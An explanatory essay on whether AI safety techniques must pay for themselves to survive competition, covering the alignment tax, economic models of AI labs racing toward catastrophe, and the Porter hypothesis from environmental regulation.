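# Must AI safety techniques be profitable to survive competition?

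## What it means for AI safety to pay for itself

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Much of this work falls to the companies that build the most capable systems, which compete for customers, staff and investment. A safety technique that raises a developer's costs or makes its product worse gives an advantage to rivals that don't use it. One proposed answer is to favour techniques that also make the product more valuable, so that developers have a commercial reason to adopt them.

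### How developers make and sell a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers make one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network makes predictions throughout an enormous body of text, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

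The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt and pick the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters may prefer an answer because it is useful or honest, or because it declines to help with something dangerous. A single training run can reinforce all of these preferences, so it is hard to say afterwards how much of RLHF is safety work and how much is product design.

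Developers sell access to the finished model through subscriptions to a chat application or through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model. API customers pay by the amount of text processed and can easily move to a competitor. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, concluded that API sales are very sensitive to any loss of performance. Some developers also publish the model's parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download.

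Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, which nobody can simply read from its parameters. One of the simpler tools is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false. A reliable probe for falsehood would help a safety team that worries about deception. It would also interest a law firm that wants to know when the model has made up a citation. Interpretability is the leading candidate for profitable safety work because its tools can serve both purposes.

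A safety technique here means anything a developer does to make harm less likely, such as changing the training method, filtering the training data, testing before release, monitoring the model in use, or deciding to wait. Alignment is narrower. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defines it as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, and treats work on it as important both commercially and for safety. The commercial value is easy to see when alignment means following instructions, but much harder to see when a model refuses a paying customer's request.

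### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by making a model safer. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Money is the most familiar form of the tax. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with RLHF to follow instructions. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that went on things like writing software and managing human raters, which cost about the same for a small model as for a large one, so the tax can shrink as a share of the whole budget as models grow.

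Delaying a model for safety work can cost a developer more than the work itself. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment first. Such a delay matters commercially because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

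Safety measures can reduce a model's performance. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The company says the model is now less capable at hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot intended this, but the change also made the model less useful to security firms that want to find vulnerabilities by attacking their own systems.

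Leike proposed a way to turn lost performance into money: work out how much extra computing power the safer model needs to catch up. Suppose it matches the less safe model only by writing two answers and keeping the better one. It then uses twice the computing power per question, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on one question in ten, the three extra answers add 30% to the bill. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts all four.)

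Researchers who work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, usually measure performance directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a "safety tax" as the fall in a model's average score on harmless tasks, such as mathematics and coding, after safety training:

$$T = \max(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}})$$

Here *J* is the average score. A model that scores 80 before safety training and 74 after it has a tax of 6. A model that goes from 80 to 83 has a tax of zero, because the maximum counts any improvement as zero. Without the maximum, its tax would be −3. If that gain is worth more to the developer than the training cost, the technique has a negative alignment tax, meaning it leaves the developer better off even without counting the harm it prevents.

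The usual size of the tax is unsettled. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, found that studies of the trade-off between safety and usefulness measure several different things. It recommends measuring both together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's talk, posted as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), also distinguished two ways a society can respond to an alignment tax. It can find the will to pay the tax, or it can do research to reduce it. Later writers have kept this distinction.

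Paying for AI safety may mean persuading one developer to bear the cost or arranging for a whole group to share it. Anthropic bore the cost alone in its six-week delay, but its longer-term plans lean towards sharing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October 2026 share-offering document as a statement that it would accept outside evaluators on its own, but that any further slowing of development would have to cover the entire industry. The delay a month later went further than that reading suggests, but only by a few weeks.

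LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two technical routes to reducing the tax. Researchers can advance kinds of AI that are easier to align, or they can reduce the tax on the kinds that developers already build. Nearly all current effort on language models takes the second route, and the method of Sun and colleagues is one example. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, their method computes one direction of change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it subtracts the part of the safety direction that opposes reasoning so that, to a first approximation, the step does not reduce reasoning ability. On models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the method improved safety and preserved general reasoning.

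*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed the training data instead. Safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, and they do not resemble the target model's reasoning. Rewriting the examples to match the target model raised its average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one safety dataset and 21.2% with another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

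Even a complete success of this sort only brings the performance tax to zero. Sun and colleagues' method still needs a second model to grade answers and a stock of reasoning problems to train on alongside the safety data, both of which cost money. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts such complexity as part of the tax, and predicts that developers will adopt safety techniques more readily when both the complexity and the loss of capability are low. A developer with no interest in safety has little reason to resist a technique with no tax, but no reason to seek it out.

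### The case for going below zero

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, wants to give developers a commercial reason to adopt safety techniques. It thinks there is too much money behind more capable AI for any realistic plan to ignore. If a technique makes a model more capable by making it safer, the company argues, developers who leave it out will ship a worse product, so even the most careless will have to adopt it. In the extreme case AE Studio imagines, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it. No such technique exists. The company cites RLHF, which every leading developer adopted, as an early and modest example, but concedes that it is flawed and will probably not work for much more powerful systems.

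In early 2025 AE Studio made this case to American policymakers by comparing alignment to clean energy. Solar power was an expensive luxury for decades, but its price has dropped from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and in many places people with no interest in the climate now choose it because it is cheap. AE Studio expects early investment to do the same for alignment. The comparison is good but limited. By AE Studio's own account, solar became cheap through deliberate research, policy support and growing scale, so governments and early buyers paid the extra cost for a long time before it went away. AE Studio's request for public money for neglected alignment research is consistent with this history. But a cheaper solar panel still replaces the same amount of coal, whereas a safety technique that developers keep adjusting for revenue may become less protective.

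Critics of AE Studio objected that alignment spending can be profitable and still earn less than other spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on alignment and earns back $1.5 million, but would have earned $3 million by spending the same amount directly on making the model more capable. The tax is still negative on the definition used here, which compares using a technique with not using it, but a profit-seeking company will compare the two investments. Critics also objected that useful safety work today reveals little about whether a safe version of a far more powerful system will be harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio accepted that these are separate questions.

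Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, offers a related argument about "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and that also improve the company's financial results over the next 3 to 12 months. An investment with the same aim that worsens those results is a tax. Elicit's main example is its own product, which breaks a research question into small steps that a user can check. Because its customers stake their reputations on the answers, the company regards being transparent and being worth buying as the same thing.

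The short window is realistic about how start-ups plan, but it means that a technique that loses money for a year and then pays for itself ten times over counts as a tax. The definition also depends on what a company expects. According to the Elicit argument, this matters because companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about. A firm that finds one has a strong reason to keep it secret, so somebody has to discover windfalls and publicise them. The argument is also compatible with regulation as a further layer of defence.

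A safety practice can benefit a company by helping it hire, even if the practice doesn't improve the product. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works largely through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, so profit is not its only reason for safety decisions.

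### Two claims inside one question

The question of whether safety techniques must be profitable to survive involves two claims. The sufficiency claim is that developers will adopt a safety technique if it makes them more profitable. The necessity claim is that competition will force them to drop a technique if it makes them less profitable. AE Studio and Elicit rely on the sufficiency claim, since they plan to find profitable techniques and let the market spread them. Leike put forward a version of the necessity claim, in which companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them.

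Cars show how the sufficiency claim can hold while the necessity claim fails. A carmaker will fit a cheap part that saves fuel, and its rivals will do the same. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, add to the price of a car and do almost nothing for the driver. Carmakers have fitted them for decades anyway, because the law requires all of them to.

In the opposite case, a hypothetical developer has one spare team of engineers. The team could build either a probe that catches invented facts and brings in $2 million a year, or a coding feature that brings in $20 million. The developer chooses the coding feature and never builds the probe, even though the probe would have made money, so the sufficiency claim fails. If the developer also cuts every safety measure that loses money, the necessity claim holds. This is the worst combination for safety, because techniques that lose money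 disappear and profitable ones do not reliably replace them.

AI has too few developers and too short a history to settle either claim. Environmental regulation has a much longer record. Governments made thousands of firms spend money to prevent harm to other people, and economists measured what happened to those firms. Economists dispute the Porter hypothesis, the claim that strict, well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Their dispute closely resembles the one over whether an alignment tax can be negative.

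## How competition treats a safety technique that costs money

According to the necessity claim, competition forces developers to drop any safety technique that makes them less profitable. Whether a technique does so depends on the sales and savings a developer would gain by dropping it, and also on the fines, lawsuits or expensive accidents that might follow.

### The survival condition

A safety technique can hold its place in a competitive market if

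$$b + d + p \ge c$$

The cost, *c*, is everything the developer gives up by using the technique. The benefits are *b*, the value of any improvement in the product or saving elsewhere in the business; *d*, the extra amount customers pay because the product is safer; and *p*, the penalty the developer avoids, multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

If a technique saves and earns a developer more than it costs, it has a negative alignment tax and needs no outside support. Otherwise, the expected penalty for not using it has to make up the difference. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year, saves $4 million by catching faults early and brings in $1 million of extra sales, leaving a shortfall of $5 million. A $20 million fine for operating without it closes the gap if the regulator catches one offender in four. If the regulator catches only one in ten, the expected fine is $2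 million, and a developer that cares only about money will switch the system off.

Research that lowers *c* and penalties that raise *p* work well together, because a developer has less reason to evade a rule that costs it $1 million than one that costs $50 million.

Safety failures can cost a developer money even when no regulator imposes a penalty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A technique that prevents such a pause saves the developer money, although nobody can say beforehand how much.

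### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two firms each have half of a market. One pays for a safety technique that its rival does without, and as a result its models are a little slower or more expensive. With every new release, the careful firm's sales shrink by 5% relative to its rival's. After *n* releases its share of the market is

$$s_n = \frac{0.95^n}{1 + 0.95^n}$$

Suppose a regulator fines the careless firm, which then has to raise prices or spend less on its next model. The table shows the careful firm's market share with no fine, with a fine that cancels half of the 5% gap, and with a fine that cancels all of it.

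| Releases | No fine | Fine cancels half the gap | Fine cancels the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 38% | 50% |

In the last column the technique still costs more than it earns, but the careful firm can keep using it indefinitely.

A firm with a 26% share is also far from bankrupt. If the whole market grew by 10% with each release, the careful firm would end up selling about three and a half times as much as when it started. But its rival, with nearly three times the revenue, could spend far more on the next model, so the 5% gap might widen. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, includes this kind of disadvantage, because careful participants pay a cost that careless ones avoid and also develop more slowly. On the other hand, the example leaves out the chance that the careful firm finds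 a cheaper version of the technique or that its rival has a serious accident.

### What weakens the pressure

Market pressure is strongest where many firms sell nearly the same thing. Competition then pushes prices down towards costs. A firm with a 3% profit margin cannot spend an extra 5% of its revenue on safety for long, but a firm with a 40% margin can. Margins tend to be higher when there are only a few sellers, because customers have fewer alternatives.

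Patient investors help too, because they will accept lower profits for a while if they expect the spending to pay off or if they support its purpose. Anthropic's shares, for example, rose recently on the news that it would delay pretraining by six weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Along with the delay, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. No particular security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

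That is encouraging but weak evidence. Six weeks is a short delay, and the same announcement called for an industry-wide slowdown and more regulation, proposals that investors may have liked for other reasons. Having money to spare makes safety spending possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a company with few rivals and high margins can just as easily keep the profit.

### Why customers pay little extra for safety

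A customer can test two models on its own work and learn within a day which is faster or more accurate. It has no comparable way to learn whether a model will behave badly once in ten million conversations or help a determined stranger make a weapon. If customers can't tell a careful developer from one that only advertises its care, they have little reason to pay more for either, and the careful developer recovers little of the cost of its care through its prices. Credible outside testing could raise *d* by giving customers something to compare.

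Even a perfectly informed customer may not pay much for safety, because much of the harm falls on other people. A software company gains from a more capable coding agent and loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital. A law firm, however, risks sanctions itself if a model invents a citation. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to fix faults that hurt their customers than to prevent harm to strangers.

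### Safety spending in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety companies would buy if they cared only about profit. It considers a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which in Tsoy's example are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The language model lowers each agency's running costs, but it sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. These accidents cost the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider pays nothing for them directly.

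The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee. Next, each firm decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally how much to produce. At every step, the companies know what has already happened and maximise their own profits.

Both kinds of safety training reduce a firm's cost per unit of output:

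$$\text{cost per unit} = a + \frac{h}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *h* (Tsoy's *b*) measures how much the remaining accidents cost. The firm contributes *k* examples of safety data and the provider contributes *n*. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for booking holidays than the firm's own. A larger *β* means accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

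The competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, and some of those sales come from other agencies. The agency counts the sales it takes from others as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formulas, with *β* set to 1, five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) bring total safety training to about 1.9 times the level that would maximise their joint profit.

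This shows that competition can encourage safety spending, but only in a limited sense. Joint industry profit is a low standard because it ignores customers. Tsoy also compares the firms' spending with "market welfare", which adds the benefit customers get from the products but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. With only two firms, the formulas imply that spending always falls short of this higher standard. Adding more firms can reduce total safety spending, because each firm earns less and so has less to gain from lowering its costs.

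The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through access fees. It also spends the money before bargaining starts. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription and has data with a *ρ* of 0.5. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, the formulas imply that the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but they don't because each firm negotiates only for itself.

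The provider invests more in safety when it charges by subscription than when it charges per token, the small unit of text by which providers usually bill. A per-token fee discourages use by making each extra use of the model more expensive. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, as long as firms find it costly to switch providers. Without switching costs, providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing.

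A minimum safety standard for the firms' finished models has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter standard makes the firms invest more, and the provider doesn't invest less in response. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, the firms may do less safety training of their own, but the total does not fall. (In a related model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation can reduce safety.) A moderate standard for the provider can even raise the industry's profits, because it makes up for the failure of the separate negotiations. A very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use the model. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

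Governments could also make the provider legally responsible for accidents. If this only transfers part of the firms' existing liability, safety spending stays the same, because the provider charges higher fees to cover it. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest.

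Tsoy's model covers smaller, more frequent errors that decline predictably with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes that additional safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so the only cost is money. Both assumptions suit a travel agency's chatbot, but they don't cover a developer that has to slow down in a race for market leadership when the possible harm far exceeds the company's worth.

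### A race between three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

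Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. But going faster also leaves less time for safety research and raises the chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the business of all three.

If the labs race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

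Two separate forces make the labs go faster than they would under the common rule. One is the prize. The other is the shared hazard: a lab that speeds up puts all three businesses in danger but counts only the danger to its own. To compare the two, Gan works out how much safer an extra month of delay must make the takeoff before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, a running total of risk in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

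$$N r + \kappa (N-1) \pi$$

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earlier money. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the first term is 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075 and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.075, so a racing lab accepts another month only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under the common rule, one of the labs gets the prize however fast they all move, and the rule includes the danger to everyone, so the required reduction is 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

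Gan also removes each force in turn. The table includes races with different numbers of labs for comparison.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same race, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Same race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
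| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the shared hazard is removed first, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. Neither force alone produces most of the gap, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will also take much bigger risks for the prize.

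One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not last either, since each would gain by breaking it.

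Better safety research reduces risk by less when labs respond to it by speeding up. In the model, if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up in response to the lower danger, it falls only to 66%. Gan similarly expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to leave the labs with as much reason to race as before. Developers may therefore offset part of the benefit of any plan that relies on improving safety techniques alone.

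Many of these numbers are assumptions, not results of the model. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets *κ* to produce that share. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power are also assumptions. The 69 months are a result that depends on all of these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the prize explains an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%.

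The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during the takeoff period, so a lab cannot gain sales by being safer. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The results are more useful for comparing one lab's restraint with a common rule than for predicting how many months either would add.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

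*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about competition with an older, simpler model. Each team has a level of skill and can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest combined score for skill and risk-taking builds the first powerful AI, and its level of precaution determines the chance of disaster. If skill and risk-taking matter about equally, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and no team knows any team's skill level, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

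The chance of disaster in this race rises to 67% when the two teams know exactly how skilled they both are, because a team with a narrow lead is tempted to cut corners. But the teams choose their precautions only once, so neither can use this information to check whether the other is keeping an agreement.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high enough, keeping pace is still stable, but racing regardless of what the other firm does is not. Restraint is also easier to sustain when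 firms are more patient or safety research is faster, so patient investors could matter here too.

In one intermediate case, if a leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, and both then race, the leader earns about 1.5% less over time than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep it from slowing down. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms do better than in a race, but each has to see what the other is doing. A firm that can hide progress inside its own laboratories for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

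Higher risk does not always slow firms down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the first player to deploy a very powerful AI gets nearly everything and the second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would ruin both players equally, whichever of them caused it, so the threat of one gives neither a reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can slow down because the follower still has a business worth protecting.

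Tan proposes that the players share the prize, or that whoever deploys an unsafe system face a large private liability. Liability adds to *p* in the survival condition, but no one could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Tan answers that a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of paying for a survivable one could still deter it from taking the risk.

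## The Porter hypothesis: how strict rules might make firms more profitable

In the survival condition, a rule helps a safety technique by adding *p*, the expected penalty for going without it. A rule might also change what the technique costs and earns. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in a short 1991 *Scientific American* essay that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive, because firms that have to pollute less discover better ways of working. Versions of the idea go back to the 1800s, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), but Porter brought it into mainstream business and policy debate.

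Many economists disliked the essay, and *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) defended it more fully. The paper considers only what a rule costs the firm that has to obey it, leaving out what clean air and water are worth to everyone else. The claim that a safety technique has a negative alignment tax likewise leaves out the harm that the technique prevents.

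### The $10 bill on the ground

Economists had usually assumed that a profit-seeking firm already makes its product in the cheapest way it can. If technology and customers' needs stay the same, a limit on pollution can only take options away. Either the firm was going to stay under the limit anyway, and the rule changes nothing, or it has to switch to something less profitable. Let *X* be everything the firm could do, *R* the part of *X* that the rule allows, and *π(x)* the profit from choosing *x*. Then

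$$\max_{x \in R} \pi(x) \le \max_{x \in X} \pi(x)$$

Nobody disputes the inequality, but Porter and van der Linde object that it compares two best choices, and a real firm has never looked through all of *X*. Its information is incomplete, its managers have limited attention, and what suits a department head may not suit the company. Economists like to say that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up. Porter and van der Linde replied that firms miss many such opportunities.

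Their first evidence was Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on efficient lighting, heating and cooling. Nearly 80% of the reported lighting projects paid for themselves within two years. A two-year payback is a return of about 50% a year. Few companies would knowingly turn that down, yet these companies carried out the projects only after joining the programme.

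### From a rule to a saving

When a rule forbids a firm's present way of working, the firm has to measure its waste, often for the first time, and search for an alternative. Sometimes it finds a change that cuts pollution and also saves money or improves the product. Porter and van der Linde call this gain an innovation offset. The net cost of the rule is the cost of complying minus the offset, so if the offset is larger, the firm ends up richer than before.

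Some innovations only make pollution cheaper to treat, but the hypothesis is about those that change the product or the production process, for example by raising the yield, reducing downtime or replacing an expensive material. Porter and van der Linde expected such gains to be common because they saw pollution as waste. A factory that pours a chemical into a river has paid for the chemical and failed to turn it into something it can sell. They compared pollution to manufacturing defects. Companies used to inspect finished goods and repair the bad ones, until they learned it was cheaper to design a process that produced fewer bad ones.

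This is also why a strict rule might cost less than a mild one. In an invented example, a mild limit leads a firm to buy a $1 million filter that saves it nothing. A tougher limit, which no filter can meet, makes the firm spend $3 million on a new process that saves $3.5 million over its life. The firm loses $1 million under the mild rule but gains $500,000 under the strict one. The Environmental Law Institute's *Innovation, Cost and Environmental Regulation* (1999) also says that small changes in a standard won't make firms re-examine how they produce things. In AI, the closest equivalent to the filter is probably a second model that screens finished answers, which adds to the cost of every answer without changing the main model.

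The argument from waste fits some AI harms much better than others. An invented citation is waste in roughly Porter's sense, since the developer pays for the computing power and the customer gets something worthless. Instructions for breaking into a hospital's network are not waste, because the criminal who asked for them gets what he wanted, and security firms pay for the same ability. Some pollution is not waste either. The economist Richard Schmalensee pointed out that nitrogen oxides often come from *efficient* combustion, so reducing them means running a boiler less efficiently. Porter and van der Linde called that an anomaly, but it may be closer to the normal case for dangerous AI capabilities, as Moonshot's decision to make Kimi worse at hacking suggests.

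### What the cases show

The most striking figures come from Dow Chemical, which federal and state rules required to close ponds where it evaporated wastewater from cleaning hydrochloric gas with caustic soda. Dow redesigned the process to clean the gas with water before using caustic soda. This reduced the amount of soda it needed and let it reuse part of the waste stream as a raw material elsewhere in the plant. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in under six weeks.

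New standards led Ciba-Geigy to re-examine the wastewater from a dye plant in New Jersey. It replaced the iron used in one step with a chemical that left no sludge, and it stopped potentially toxic product from escaping into the water. The yield rose by 40%, and the two changes saved $740,000 a year. Porter and van der Linde add in a footnote that the plant later closed, so even a much better process may not be enough to keep a factory open.

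In other cases the size of the gain depends on the comparison. One 3M plant spent $60,000 on switching from a solvent to a water-based liquid for coating tablets. This saved $15,000 a year in solvent and spared 3M $180,000 of pollution-control equipment, so the switch cost $120,000 less upfront than the equipment would have. But if no rule had called for the equipment, 3M would have saved only the $15,000 a year and needed four years to recover its $60,000. AI safety tools can look profitable for the same reason. A developer might buy one because it is cheaper than some other way of satisfying a regulator, and cancel the contract when the regulator stops enforcing the rule.

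Porter and van der Linde also had some broader evidence from INFORM, an environmental research group, which identified 181 things that 29 American chemical plants had done to produce less waste. Only one raised net costs. Of the 38 with data on payback, nearly two thirds had recovered the initial investment within six months. But INFORM counted only steps that plants had taken, so a plant that searched for a cheap improvement and found nothing added no entry to the list. For this reason, the Environmental Law Institute warns of a possible selection effect in all the case studies.

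Porter and van der Linde conceded that no number of examples can prove the general claim. They added that nobody had produced an opposing set of case studies in which offsets proved unlikely or impossible. That point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that bought a filter and lost money on it makes an uninteresting case study, so such cases may go unwritten.

### What a good rule is for

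They never claimed that any strict rule would do. A well-designed one, they argued, can serve six purposes:

1. It alerts companies to waste and to possible improvements that they have overlooked.
2. It makes them gather information. The Toxics Release Inventory required more than 20,000 American plants to report their releases of some 320 chemicals, and reporting often led to reductions that no rule had demanded.
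3. It makes companies more certain that an environmental investment will be worth something.
4. It puts pressure on a complacent firm, much as a strong competitor or a demanding customer would.
5. It stops rivals from gaining ground by refusing to invest while the new methods are still expensive.
6. It secures the improvement when innovation does *not* cover the cost.

The last two purposes would justify a common rule for AI developers even if every safety technique lost money, so someone can reject Porter's optimism and still want the rule.

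Porter and van der Linde gave three principles for designing such rules. The regulator should set the goal and leave the method to industry. The rule should encourage continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology. And the process should leave as little uncertainty as possible at every stage, for instance by committing the regulator to keep a standard for five years. They thought American law did badly on all three, and singled out its frequent use of phrases like "best available technology". A firm that has installed the officially best equipment has no reason to look for anything better. Jaffe and Palmer point out in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* that even where the law left the method open, a firm got its permit more easily if it used the technology on which the regulator had based the standard.

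They preferred pollution taxes and tradable permits, which reward a firm for going beyond the standard. These can also change who in a company looks for ways to cut pollution. After the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, responsibility for these emissions moved from engineers and chemists to senior executives such as financial vice-presidents, who treated the permits as assets.

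Porter and van der Linde made an exception for extremely hazardous pollution that needs immediate action, where requiring a specific technology may be the only workable solution. People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI could reasonably argue that this exception applies to them. Rules that name a method are also easy to check, while a regulator who can measure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney has no equally good way to measure the chance that a model will deceive someone next year.

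### "There is no free lunch here"

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied to Porter and van der Linde in the same journal issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They argued that if a cleaner process saved money, firms would generally already be using it. They accepted that offsets exist but regarded them as special cases, tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. They concluded that environmental programmes have to be justified by the value of a better environment.

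Part of their reply to the case studies was that hundreds of thousands of American firms had to follow environmental rules, so it would be strange if none came out ahead. Suppose there are 200,000 firms and a rule raises profits at one in a thousand. That gives 200 true success stories to write about, even though the rule costs the other 199,800 firms money.

They also contacted some of the firms that Porter and van der Linde had cited. Officials at Dow and three other companies each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* Nationally, pollution control cost $102 billion in 1992, and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion.

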